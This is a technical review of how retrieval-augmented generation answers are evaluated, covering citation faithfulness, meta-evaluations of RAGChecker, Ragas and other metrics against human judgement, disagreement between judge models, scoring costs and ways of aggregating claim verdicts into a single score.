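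Judging support is difficult for people as well as models. Thakur and colleagues collected about 11,000 human judgements of the 2024 answers and compared them with GPT-4o's. The labels matched 56% of the time when assessors worked from scratch and 72% when they could see GPT-4o's label first, though some of the increase may come from assessors deferring to the model. People working from scratch found no support for 35% of the sentences, while GPT-4o found none for 18%.

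A separate person re-examined 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors. This person agreed with GPT-4o in just over half of them and with the original assessor in 31% to 37%. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle of a long passage. GPT-4o tended to overlook the ends of sentences, or to label a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme.

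### Reports written by research agents

A research agent is a system that searches many times, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Several recent tests score the citations in these reports, but they measure different things. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives results from two, DRBench and DRACO. *O-Researcher* (2026) compares a new agent with commercial ones on a third, DeepResearchGym. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, tested two leading models on a simpler task, in which the organisers supplied ten scientific papers for each question.

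| Test | What the score measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| DRBench | Whether the cited web page supports the claim | 78% for OpenAI Deep Research, 94% for Claude with search |
| DRACO | Citation quality, graded with a rubric | 65% for the best system |
| DeepResearchGym | Citation precision | 31% for Perplexity Deep Research, 33% for o3 Deep Research, 51% for O-Researcher-72B |
| LongEval | Share of cited papers that the organisers had marked as relevant | 90% for GPT-5.5, 100% for Claude Opus 4.7 |

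LongEval's measure is the easiest to misread, because a paper can be relevant to the question without supporting the sentence that cites it. Michaels and Johnson checked support separately with Ragas and found that the cited papers supported only 42% of GPT-5.5's claims and 53% of Claude Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.5's figure rose to 56% when the judge could check all ten papers, so about one in seven of its claims were supported only by a paper that the answer didn't cite.

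A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, received selected chunks instead of whole papers. The cited papers supported 74% of its claims, but its answers contained 21% of the nuggets, compared with 31% for GPT-5.5 and 44% for Claude Opus 4.7. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the larger models wrote mostly from what they had learned in training. That is plausible, but the test had 47 questions and one judge model, and nobody had compared its judgments with human ones. A judge can easily miss a supporting sentence in ten scientific papers.

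The definition of "citation recall" also varies between tests. On DeepResearchGym, Perplexity's agent had a recall of 99% and a precision of 31%. That combination is practically impossible under TREC's 2026 formulas, because a recall of 99% would require nearly every citation to support its sentence. DeepResearchGym's definition must be looser, perhaps counting any claim that has a citation, even if the citation doesn't support it.

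A working link doesn't show that the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) applies three checks to reports from 14 models: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the right topic and whether it supports the stated fact. Models did well on the first two and worst on the third. More searching made factual accuracy worse while the other two results held steady, so a dashboard that tracked only links and topics would not have shown the decline. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that existing tests of research agents assess the quality of reports and the support for claims but don't check that the cited addresses exist.

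When a report cites the wrong source, the mistake may have begun several steps earlier. Many research agents are teams of smaller agents, in which one searches, another summarises and a third writes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces each unsupported sentence to the agent that introduced the error. Corrections based on that diagnosis raised citation recall by about 5% and precision by 3 to 7 percentage points without lowering the quality of the reports. The gains are modest, but a score for the finished report alone would not have shown where to make the corrections.

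### Citing a passage the model did not use

All of these measures compare a sentence with a source. Wallat and colleagues object that a citation can pass this comparison and still misrepresent where the sentence came from. For example, a model may write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then look for a document that supports it. They call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped to cause it.

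They tested Command R+, a model trained for RAG, on real Google queries with five Wikipedia passages each:

1. The model wrote an answer with citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again with the altered passage among its documents.
4. If the same phrase appeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

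The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had previously judged it relevant without citing it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Adding two or three words was often enough to make the model cite a passage, which suggests that it was matching words instead of reporting the sources it had used.

The 57% rate applies to doctored passages, not to citations in ordinary answers. The experiment also tested only one model, from 2024, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. An ordinary support check would catch many of these citations, because a passage that merely contains the words "Emperor penguin" usually doesn't support a claim about the bird's size. The more worrying case, in which the passage supports the claim but the model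 never used it, is much harder to observe.

How much that case matters depends on what the citation is for. A resident who wants to confirm that the wall cost £14 million only needs a document that gives the figure, whether the model read it before or after settling on the answer. Wallat and colleagues would reply that many readers can't check so easily. In law and medicine the documents are complex, and people may trust an answer because it appears to come from them. The case also matters to developers, because correcting the cited document won't correct the answer if the model wrote the £14 million from memory. Changing the figure in that document and asking again would reveal the problem. Citation precision and recall wouldn't, because they would be perfect whether the figure came from the document or from memory.

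## Which scores agree better with human judgement?

A meta-evaluation tests a metric by having people grade the same answers and comparing the two sets of grades. The result is usually a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets follow a straight line, while Spearman's measures only how similarly they rank the answers. Both depend on what people were asked to grade, so a metric can closely match human grades for support from the documents but poorly predict which answer people prefer.

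### RAGChecker and 280 pairs of answers

Ru and colleagues tested RAGChecker on answers from their eight systems. For each of the 28 possible pairs of systems, they took one question from each of ten domains, which gave 280 pairs of answers. Two annotators compared each pair on correctness, completeness and overall quality, using a five-point scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". The researchers converted these ratings to numbers from −2 to 2 and correlated them with the difference between a metric's scores for the two answers.

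An annotator would probably prefer the flood-defence answer if it also named the main funder. That addition would raise groundedness by only 0.02, to 10/13 = 0.77, but would raise recall from 0.70 to 0.80 and F1 from 0.64 to 0.70.

The table gives correlations with the annotators, multiplied by 100.

| Measure | Overall, Pearson | Overall, Spearman | Completeness, Pearson | Completeness, Spearman |
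|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | 61.9 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.1 |
| Ragas answer similarity | 48.3 | 57.2 | 53.2 | 61.4 |
| One annotator with the other | 70.1 | 68.9 | 71.9 | 68.4 |

RAGChecker agreed best with human judgements of overall quality, but the size of its lead depends on the statistic. It is almost 14 points ahead of the best Ragas metric on Pearson correlation and less than four ahead on Spearman. On completeness, Ragas answer similarity has the highest Spearman correlation. With 280 pairs, gaps of three or four points could easily be due to chance. Answer similarity is also very simple, because an embedding model just compares the whole answer with the reference answer and returns one number, without extracting any claims.

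The paper's main table shows only the best metric from each rival framework, so it leaves out groundedness. In the appendix, the overall Pearson correlation for groundedness is 7.8 for Ragas, 8.8 for ARES and 19.5 for TruLens. With this sample size, the Ragas figure is indistinguishable from zero.

These figures confirm that groundedness is a poor guide to overall quality. They don't show that these metrics measure support badly, because nobody asked the annotators which answer had better support in the chunks. The eight systems also had similar average groundedness, from 88% to 96%, so there was little difference for the metrics to detect.

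The study design probably favoured metrics that use a reference answer. Annotators saw each answer beside a GPT-4 critique comparing it with the reference, and were told to consider both the answer and the critique. Annotators who relied on the critique were judging answers much as RAGChecker does, by comparison with a reference.

### One system and 96 questions

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested metrics from four libraries (Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) on a telecommunications company's system. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about the company's documents, and the system answered them using GPT-3.5 and five retrieved passages. Two evaluators rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance and the right amount of detail. Their ratings correlated at 0.85.

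The groundedness and hallucination metrics, which use no reference answer, correlated weakly with the human ratings. RAGChecker's metrics correlated very strongly, particularly recall. METEOR, an older measure that compares an answer's words with those of the reference, also correlated surprisingly well.

RAGChecker's claim recall measures only the search, not the system's answer, yet its correlation with the ratings of those answers was close to 0.7. A plain count of how many of the needed words the search had found had a correlation of only 0.35. Brabant doubts that measuring retrieval alone could produce such a high correlation, and suggests that claim recall also partly reflects how hard each question is.

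An extreme example of the problem is a hypothetical metric that estimates how easy a question is from the question alone. The ratings below are invented.

| Question | Ease score | People's rating of system A | People's rating of system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the wall open? | 0.9 | 5 | 4 |
| Who paid for it? | 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
| How did it perform in the flood? | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |

Within each system, the ease score has a 0.98 correlation with people's ratings. But it gives both systems the same average, so a developer can't use it to see that system A is better. Studying only one system wouldn't reveal this flaw.

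Brabant recommends comparing answers from at least two systems to the same question. Ru and colleagues did this, so their test is the stronger evidence for RAGChecker despite the problem with the critiques. Brabant's test is more useful for ruling metrics out, since a metric that barely correlates with the ratings can't be measuring what the evaluators rated. However, 15 of the 96 questions had no answer in the documents, and metrics differ in how they score a correct "I don't know", which may have lowered some of the correlations.

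### Finer units or a reference answer?

Both studies favour RAGChecker. Unlike a typical groundedness score, it checks single claims and has a reference answer. Either advantage could explain its lead, so the studies don't show that checking claims works better than scoring whole answers.

Ru and colleagues' appendix allows a rough comparison. In the table below, ROUGE-L measures the overlap between an answer's words and the reference's. CRUD-RAG, a framework designed for Chinese, turns the reference into questions and counts how many the answer can resolve.

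| Metric | Reference answer? | Smaller units? | Overall Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | Yes | Claims | 61.9 |
| Ragas answer similarity | Yes | No | 48.3 |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | Words only | 43.1 |
| CRUD-RAG recall | Yes | Questions | 41.3 |
| Ragas answer correctness | Yes | Partly | 38.0 |
| TruLens groundedness | No | Statements | 19.5 |
| ARES answer relevance | No | No | 17.8 |
| Ragas answer relevance | No | No | 10.3 |
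| ARES groundedness | No | No | 8.8 |
| Ragas groundedness | No | Statements | 7.8 |

These are the five highest and five lowest of the 14 metrics. All of the top five use a reference answer, and none of the bottom five does. Whether a metric scores smaller units, such as statements, is a much weaker guide to its rank. Ragas groundedness checks every statement and came last, while ROUGE-L, which compares wording rather than meaning, came third. This suggests that the reference answer accounts for most of RAGChecker's lead over groundedness scores. Checking individual claims may account for its lead over answer similarity, although the two differ in other ways.

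A cleaner test would give every judge the same reference answer and change only the units being judged. Zhang's comparison of judging methods comes close. Judges split the candidate answer into claims, split the reference answer into claims and looked for each one in the candidate, split both texts, or applied a rubric to the whole answer. The table shows accuracy on ASQA, where half of the candidates lack half of the reference's content.

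| What the judge splits | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (whole-answer rubric) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| The reference answer | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

When the reference was held constant, splitting text into smaller units improved or reduced agreement with human judgement depending on whether the judge split the reference or the answer. A judge can use a list of the reference's claims to find what the answer omits, but can't do this with a list of the answer's own claims. RAGChecker's recall also checks the answer against the reference's claims, which is consistent with its strong results in Brabant's study. Splitting the reference used 28–29% more tokens than scoring with the rubric.

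The result partly follows from how Zhang made the labels. An answer counted as partial because half of the reference was missing, and a judge that checks each reference claim tests for almost exactly that. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers personally and was more lenient, accepting, for instance, an answer that gave the date when the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, although the reference also covered its passage through Congress. Under these 60 labels, splitting the reference came last with all three judges and splitting the answer came first. The methods differed by only a few answers and Zhang was the only labeller, but the results suggest that the best method depends on how much people mind an omission.

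Zhang's smaller tests also show that judges rely heavily on the reference. On 40 TruthfulQA answers, removing it cut their accuracy from above 90% to between 55% and 75%, whether or not they split the answer.

*Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* presents Q-CARE, a framework that needs no reference answer. Q-CARE splits the question into sub-questions and the answer into claims, then measures the share of sub-questions that the answer resolves and the share of claims that the chunks support. On questions from eight datasets, its scores correlated better with human judgements than those of four other metrics, including RAGChecker.

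That would be strong evidence for small units if the human judgements were independent of the method. However, the annotators followed Q-CARE's steps, matching sub-questions, claims and chunks as the program does. A metric that defines a good answer differently would correlate less well with these labels even if it worked perfectly. Without a reference answer, Q-CARE might also fail to detect that the flood-defence answer leaves out the funder.

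No study covered here varies the scoring units and the reference separately on long answers that people have graded independently. So RAGChecker's correlations with human judgement support its method as a whole, not the specific choice to split answers into claims.

### When two judges disagree

Human ratings are expensive, so many teams compare one judge model with another instead. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, found that the result can depend heavily on what the judges rate. The study compared ordinary RAG with a wiki on 13 questions about 24 research papers. To build the wiki, a language model rewrote the papers as linked pages, which an agent then browsed to answer each question. The answers were long, averaging 385 words for RAG and 740 for the wiki.

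GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the 26 answers holistic scores from 1 to 10 on four criteria, without knowing which system wrote each answer.

| Criterion | Rank correlation between the judges | Gemini's average minus GPT-5.4's |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.04 | +2.27 |
| Naming of contradictory findings | 0.41 | +1.50 |
| A unified narrative | 0.65 | +1.12 |
| Connections between two or more papers | 0.81 | +0.19 |

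On groundedness, the two judges' rankings were almost unrelated, and the judges disagreed on which system was better. GPT-5.4 gave RAG an average of 7.00 and the wiki 6.31, while Gemini gave RAG 8.15 and the wiki 9.69. On one question, GPT-5.4 scored RAG 9 and the wiki 6, while Gemini scored them 4 and 10. A team using only one of these judges would not have known that the other reversed its conclusion.

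The judges agreed best on connections between papers, the only criterion that involved counting something. Cochran suggests that concrete definitions make judges more reliable but doesn't claim to have shown it. There were only four criteria, and they differed in other ways too. For example, Gemini gave nearly all of the wiki's answers close to full marks for groundedness, which left little variation for GPT-5.4's scores to match. Agreement between the judges also doesn't mean that either was right, since no person rated the answers on these criteria.

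Some teams combine several judges to reduce their dependence on any one model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, also choose the judges separately for each text. They train a small model for each judge to predict, from features such as the text's length and readability, when its score will be close to a human expert's. They use these predictions to pick judges from a pool of ten and to give more weight to those likely to be reliable. The resulting scores ranked answers more like people did than those of any single judge or fixed panel. The method reduces human grading but still needs human scores for training.

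### A claim checker that failed its human test

Cochran also checked the answers claim by claim, using Claude Opus 4.7 to extract the claims and GPT-5.4 to compare each cited claim with its cited passages. In the first results, the passages supported 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims and 18.9% of RAG's.

Two annotators then labelled 100 of the claims without knowing that two systems were involved. Cochran had decided in advance that, to pass, the checker had to agree with people on at least 70% of claims, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.40. The annotators agreed with each other on 94 claims. The checker agreed with one of them on 54 and with the other on 50.

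The comparison exposed a fault in the program, which had kept only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage it sent to GPT-5.4. RAG's passages were about 2,500 characters long and the wiki's about 430, so the cut removed evidence for 128 of RAG's 132 cited claims but for none of the wiki's 241.

| | Checker, evidence cut short | Checker, full evidence | Annotators (50 claims per system) |
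|---|---|---|---|
| RAG claims supported | 18.9% | 53.8% | 78% and 78% |
| Wiki claims supported | 40.2% | 41.5% | 78% and 86% |
| RAG claims unsupported | 34.1% | 12.1% | 16% and 16% |
| Wiki claims unsupported | 6.2% | 7.1% | 6% and 10% |

After the fault was fixed, the checker scored RAG higher than the wiki on supported claims, where the wiki had previously led. The annotators' labels didn't establish a lead for either system. Cochran withdrew the claim that the wiki's citations were better and the proposed explanation for it.

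Running the checker twice would not have revealed the fault, because its errors were consistent. When Cochran repeated the RAG checks with the evidence still cut short, only 19 of the 132 verdicts changed and the overall rates stayed close to the originals.

Even the corrected checker agreed with one annotator on only 69 claims and with the other on 65, below the passing mark in both cases. Cochran never had the annotators settle their six disagreements, and the checker could have agreed with a settled set of labels on as many as 70 claims. In every remaining error, the annotators accepted a claim that the checker labelled partly supported or, in a few cases, contradicted. The annotators and the checker had the same instruction to be strict about partial support, but the checker applied it much more literally.

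Snowflake's test of the TruLens judge found the opposite problem, as 22% of the claims the judge passed lacked support. A developer therefore can't tell whether a checker's scores are too high or too low without comparing some of its verdicts with people's.

The study does not show that checking claims is less reliable than holistic scoring. The claim checker failed a test against human judgement, but the study did not run that test on the holistic scores.

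### Close averages, different errors

Other studies have found much closer agreement between people and Ragas-style groundedness scores. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts rated the groundedness of 50 answers from 0 to 1. Their ratings correlated at 0.96 with each other, and each expert's ratings correlated at above 0.77 with Ragas scores from GPT-5.1.

That is far from the 0.08 in Ru and colleagues' test, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the experts rated groundedness itself, while Ru and colleagues' annotators chose the better answer overall. This test also used a newer judge, GPT-5.1 instead of Llama 3 70B, and took its questions from collections with short answers. According to the paper, 50 answers are too few to show whether Ragas would rank its 122 system configurations as people would.

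*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that includes its own version of the Ragas metrics, and compares scores with human labels in more detail. The team wrote 30 questions about each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o mini answered the questions, split the answers into 383 statements and checked each one against the retrieved chunks. Two people then checked the same statements.

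| Document | Average score from the judge | Average score from people | Statements labelled alike | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa between the two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.83 | 0.92 | 90.1% | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Policy brief | 0.98 | 0.95 | 93.1% | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| *Alice* | 0.89 | 0.91 | 90.3% | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The averages are close, and the judge gave the same label as people to at least 90% of statements. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was low for all three documents and about zero for the policy brief.

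A judge can match people's average score without finding the same errors. Suppose an answer set has 100 statements. People mark five as unsupported, and the judge marks five different ones. Both averages are 0.95 and the labels match on 90 statements, but the judge has found none of the errors people marked, and kappa is −0.05.

Rehman and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the small number of unsupported statements, and they are right that a few labels can change kappa a lot when nearly every statement passes. They also report a measure of agreement that is less sensitive to this imbalance, and it was 0.89 or higher. But the two people reached kappas of 0.60 to 0.75 on the same statements, so it was possible to agree on the errors. A judge that passed every statement would probably have matched people about as often as GPT-4o mini did.

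The judge agreed with people more closely on retrieval, with kappas of 0.59 to 0.72 on whether each of the 450 retrieved chunks was useful. However, it scored the search somewhat higher than they did for every document. Useful and useless chunks were both common, so these kappas are more convincing than the raw agreement on groundedness.

The conditions were also easier than in the other studies. Every question had an answer in its document, and the answers averaged about four statements each. The annotators worked from statements the judge had extracted, so the study didn't test whether the judge split the answers accurately. The close averages support using such a score to estimate how well a similar system is doing, but not to find the unsupported claims in a long answer.

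When almost every answer is good, even people can seem to disagree. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated a working system's answers for groundedness and gave an average of 4.78 out of 5, while the judge model gave 4.82. The annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, because there were almost no bad answers for them to agree about. To test whether its judge can recognise unsupported claims, a team needs a sample that contains plenty of them, even if it has to add some deliberately.

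## When is a single score good enough?

Someone choosing between two systems needs to know which is better, and a list of verdicts on 12 claims doesn't show that. Ru and colleagues designed RAGChecker for both developers and users. Developers want to find the causes of errors, so they get the separate metrics for search and generation. Users who want to pick the best system get one number, F1, which is 0.64 for the flood-defence answer.

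F1 is an aggregate score, so computing it still requires claims and verdicts. A holistic score doesn't require them, and for some tasks it works nearly as well.

### Where whole-answer ratings hold up

Splitting text into smaller facts helps least when the grader only needs a pass or a fail. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of fact-checking models, tested splitting each claim into smaller facts, usually two to four, and passing the claim only if every fact had support. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, results for specialised checkers were mixed, and the cost rose two- to fourfold. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy. But these claims were already fairly short, so the test doesn't show that a judge can rate a 12-claim answer all at once.

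Splitting a claim into smaller ones can also introduce errors. When Akhter and colleagues gave a model the smaller claims without verdicts or separate evidence, its F1 on the fact-checking collection MMM-Fact was 0.07 lower than when it judged the original claim.

Whole-answer ratings also did well on answers that are simple lists. Zhang tested four judges on QAMPARI, a collection of questions with many short answers, where half of the candidate answers were missing half of the list. With the whole-answer rubric, every judge was right at least 99% of the time. Splitting the reference did no better in practice and used 63–69% more tokens, though on ASQA the same split was well worth the extra tokens. Zhang recommends trying a rubric before anything more elaborate.

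*VetScore*, the measure for veterinary answers, had the opposite result. When a judge gave each passage one risk-adjusted support score in a single call, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.29 to 0.49, depending on the model. Checking claims and rating their potential harm separately raised the correlation to between 0.68 and 0.80. The comparison favoured the longer method, though, because the experts rated only individual claims, and the researchers used that method's own formula to turn those ratings into overall scores.

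A holistic judge can also use a reference answer, and having one seems to matter more for agreement with people than splitting the answer does. In Ragas's Answer Accuracy metric, the judge compares the answer with the reference twice, swapping the two texts the second time. Like the two-prompt groundedness score, this should give 0.5 to any partly correct answer. But over hundreds of questions, such coarse ratings can still show which system's answers match the references more often.

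### Five scores without any claims

Muhamed (2025), in *CCRS*, tested whether one judge model could replace a claim-based pipeline. Llama 3 70B receives five prompts about each answer, and every prompt tells it to print a score from 0 to 100 and nothing else:

- Contextual coherence: does the answer follow from the retrieved text without contradicting it?
- Question relevance: does it address the question?
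- Information density: is it informative without being wordy?
- Answer correctness: do its facts agree with the reference answer?
- Information recall: how much of the reference's essential content does it include?

Muhamed used 4,719 biomedical questions to compare six RAG systems, which make 15 pairs. The table shows how many pairs had a statistically significant difference on each metric.

| Metric | Pairs of systems told apart |
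|---|---|
| CCRS question relevance | 14 |
| CCRS information recall | 13 |
| CCRS answer correctness | 12 |
| RAGChecker recall | 12 |
| RAGChecker groundedness | 12 |
| CCRS contextual coherence | 11 |
| CCRS information density | 11 |
| RAGChecker precision | 3 |

Computing all five CCRS scores was also about five times faster than computing the three RAGChecker metrics.

This is a good result for speed, but a metric can tell systems apart without ranking them correctly. A word count, for example, would reliably separate a terse model from a wordy one. Muhamed had no human ratings to compare with and acknowledges this as a significant limitation. The two frameworks' recall scores correlated at only 0.50, so they often disagreed about which answers were complete.

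The CCRS scores for relevance and correctness also need care. Between 65% and 85% of each system's answers got full marks for relevance, so those answers can't be ranked by that score. For correctness, 70% of the score depends on matching the reference word for word. A correct long answer will almost never do that, and without an exact match it can score at most 0.30.

### Eight dimensions in one call

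A single judge call per answer can still show roughly what went wrong if the judge rates several named qualities. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (Chhabra, Medrano and Verma, 2026) describes such a framework for technical support at Dell. The judge receives the conversation, the case details, the retrieved text and the reply. It returns eight scores from 0 to 1, each with a short reason, and a program combines them into a weighted total. The table compares two models on short queries.

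| Dimension | Weight | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply has support in the evidence | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Retrieved text is relevant to the case | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Retrieved text is sufficient | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Reply is helpful | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Reply is the right type of answer | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Commands, versions and error codes are intact | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
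| Reply identifies the right problem | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Steps suit the case | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| **Weighted total** | **1.00** | **0.74** | **0.72** |

The models' total scores are too close to separate them, but the differences on individual dimensions could still affect which one a company chooses. Llama's replies were better supported, so a company worried about invented instructions might prefer it. A company that wants to close cases quickly might prefer gpt-oss, whose replies were more helpful.

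The dimensions may not be fully separate. Both models used the same retrieval pipeline and conversation histories, so their scores for the retrieved text should have been about equal. But on longer queries, the judge rated the sufficiency of that text at 0.74 for gpt-oss and 0.65 for Llama. The judge may have rated the retrieved text higher when the reply was better. If so, a low score could lead a developer to try to fix a retriever that works.

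The weighted total can also hide a serious fault. If a reply corrupts a command, scores 0 for that dimension and gets full marks for the rest, its total is still 0.90, which falls in the framework's band for "no meaningful issues". In practice, a bad command would probably lower some of the other scores too, but a minimum score for each dimension would be safer.

For the flood-defence answer, a low sufficiency score would correctly suggest a gap in the search, but it would not show which claims about the flood were invented.

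### What 500 questions cost

Suppose a team tests 500 questions like the running example. Scoring each answer with two holistic prompts takes 1,000 calls to the judge model. RAGChecker's four comparisons need 154 verdicts per question, or 77,000 in all.

The judge can return many of those verdicts in a single call. It could check all 22 claims (12 from the answer and 10 from the reference) against one chunk at a time, which takes six calls. It needs two more calls to compare the answer and the reference with each other and two to extract the claims, for a total of ten.

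| Method | Result for each answer | Calls for 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight dimensions | Eight scores with reasons | 500 |
| Two holistic prompts | One score | 1,000 |
| Ragas groundedness | A verdict and a reason for each claim | 1,000 |
| RAGChecker's F1 only, shared calls | 22 verdicts | 2,000 |
| CCRS | Five scores | 2,500 |
| All RAGChecker metrics, shared calls | 154 verdicts | 5,000 |
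| All RAGChecker metrics, one verdict per call | 154 verdicts | 78,000 |

The last row includes 1,000 calls to extract the claims. The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, because calls vary in length. Chhabra and colleagues estimate that one eight-dimension call costs $0.014 at GPT-4.1's prices, or about $7 for 500 answers. If a single-verdict call used 500 input tokens and 50 output tokens, 77,000 such calls would cost about $160 at the same prices.

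Either sum is small compared with the cost of writing the reference answers. If each one took an expert half an hour, 500 would take 250 hours. CCRS also needs reference answers, so dropping the claims doesn't avoid the largest expense. The price of scoring matters more for live traffic, where a service may answer thousands of questions every day.

### Turning claim verdicts into one number

A team that already has a verdict on each claim may still need to report one number, and how it combines the verdicts can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose two systems answer the same three questions.

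| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer: supported claims | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Second answer: supported claims | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Third answer: supported claims | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| **Average over claims** | 10/12 = **0.83** | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| **Average over answers** | (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 | (0.67 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = **0.72** |
| **Share of answers with no unsupported claim** | 2/3 = **0.67** | 0/3 = 0 |

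System A scores higher on the average over claims because its longest answer is fully supported. System B scores higher when every answer counts equally, because A's third answer failed completely. A scores higher on the share of answers with no unsupported claims, because each of B's answers contains at least one.

The rankings of real systems also change. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) compared eight systems on the 149 English questions from their earlier legal benchmark. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not settle it. The table shows three of the systems.

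| Retriever and model | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with a hallucinated claim | Answers with a contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 14.7% |
| E5, Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 5.3% |

GPT-4 hallucinated a smaller share of its claims than Mixtral, but more of its answers contained a hallucination, probably because its answers were more than twice as long. Counting only contradictions moved the GPT-5 system from second worst of the eight systems to best. The contradiction rates in the last column need caution, however, because some systems in the study have a higher rate of contradicted answers than of hallucinated ones, which shouldn't be possible if every contradiction also counts as a hallucination.

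Another option is to report the score of the worst part of each question. In the flood-defence answer, the part about the flood scores 0/3 = 0, compared with 0.75 overall, and the program can report which part it was. But each part has only a few claims, so one mistaken verdict can change the result a lot. Questions with more parts also tend to get lower scores, because there are more parts that could score badly.

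Severity weights make dangerous errors count for more. *VetScore* uses a judge model to rate from 1 to 5 how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong. The program raises that rating, w, to the power 2.426:

weighted score = sum of w^2.426 for supported claims ÷ sum of w^2.426 for all claims

The exponent is set so that claims rated 5 carry half the weight when all five ratings are equally common. Under a plain average, a 20-claim medical answer scores 0.95 whether its one unsupported claim is a drug dose or the year a clinic opened. With the dose rated 5, the year rated 1 and the other 18 claims rated 2, the weighted score is 0.66 if only the dose is unsupported and 0.99 if only the year is.

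These weights depend on another judgement that people find difficult. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the veterinary annotators reached 0.62 on whether a claim had support but only 0.47 on how harmful it could be. Even a weighted average can hide one dangerous claim in a long answer. The ratings may be more useful for flagging any claim rated 4 or 5 that lacks support. With the strongest judges, this caught at least 80% of the passages that the experts' ratings marked as high risk, though with some false alarms.

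### Matching the summary to the decision

When a team is choosing between two systems, the average over answers is usually the best summary, because it gives every question equal weight and doesn't reward the wordier system. If the team has reference answers, F1 is a better score to average than groundedness. The same judge should score both systems on the same questions. One number is enough if the gap is large, but a close result can depend on the judge. Chhabra and colleagues found no significant difference between the two support models on short queries when GPT-4 was the judge, but gpt-oss was clearly ahead when Llama 3.3 was the judge. In a case like that, the team should compare the separate dimensions or read some of the answers.

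A release decision requires a limit on bad answers, which an average can't provide. The team should instead use the share of answers with no unsupported claims, and require a person to review any unsupported claim with a high harm rating. The team should also set a minimum for recall, or a system could pass by saying very little. Even if none of 500 test answers contains a dangerous error, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, and higher if the judge misses some errors.

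Routine monitoring can rely on a cheap score that needs no reference answer, such as one based on two holistic prompts or a set of named dimensions, averaged over a sample of each week's answers. A sudden change matters more than the level, as long as the judge and its prompt stay the same. The team should also track each topic separately. If 2% of questions are about floods and their average score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the overall average drops by only 0.01. When a topic's score falls, a claim-by-claim check of a few dozen answers from that week should show why.
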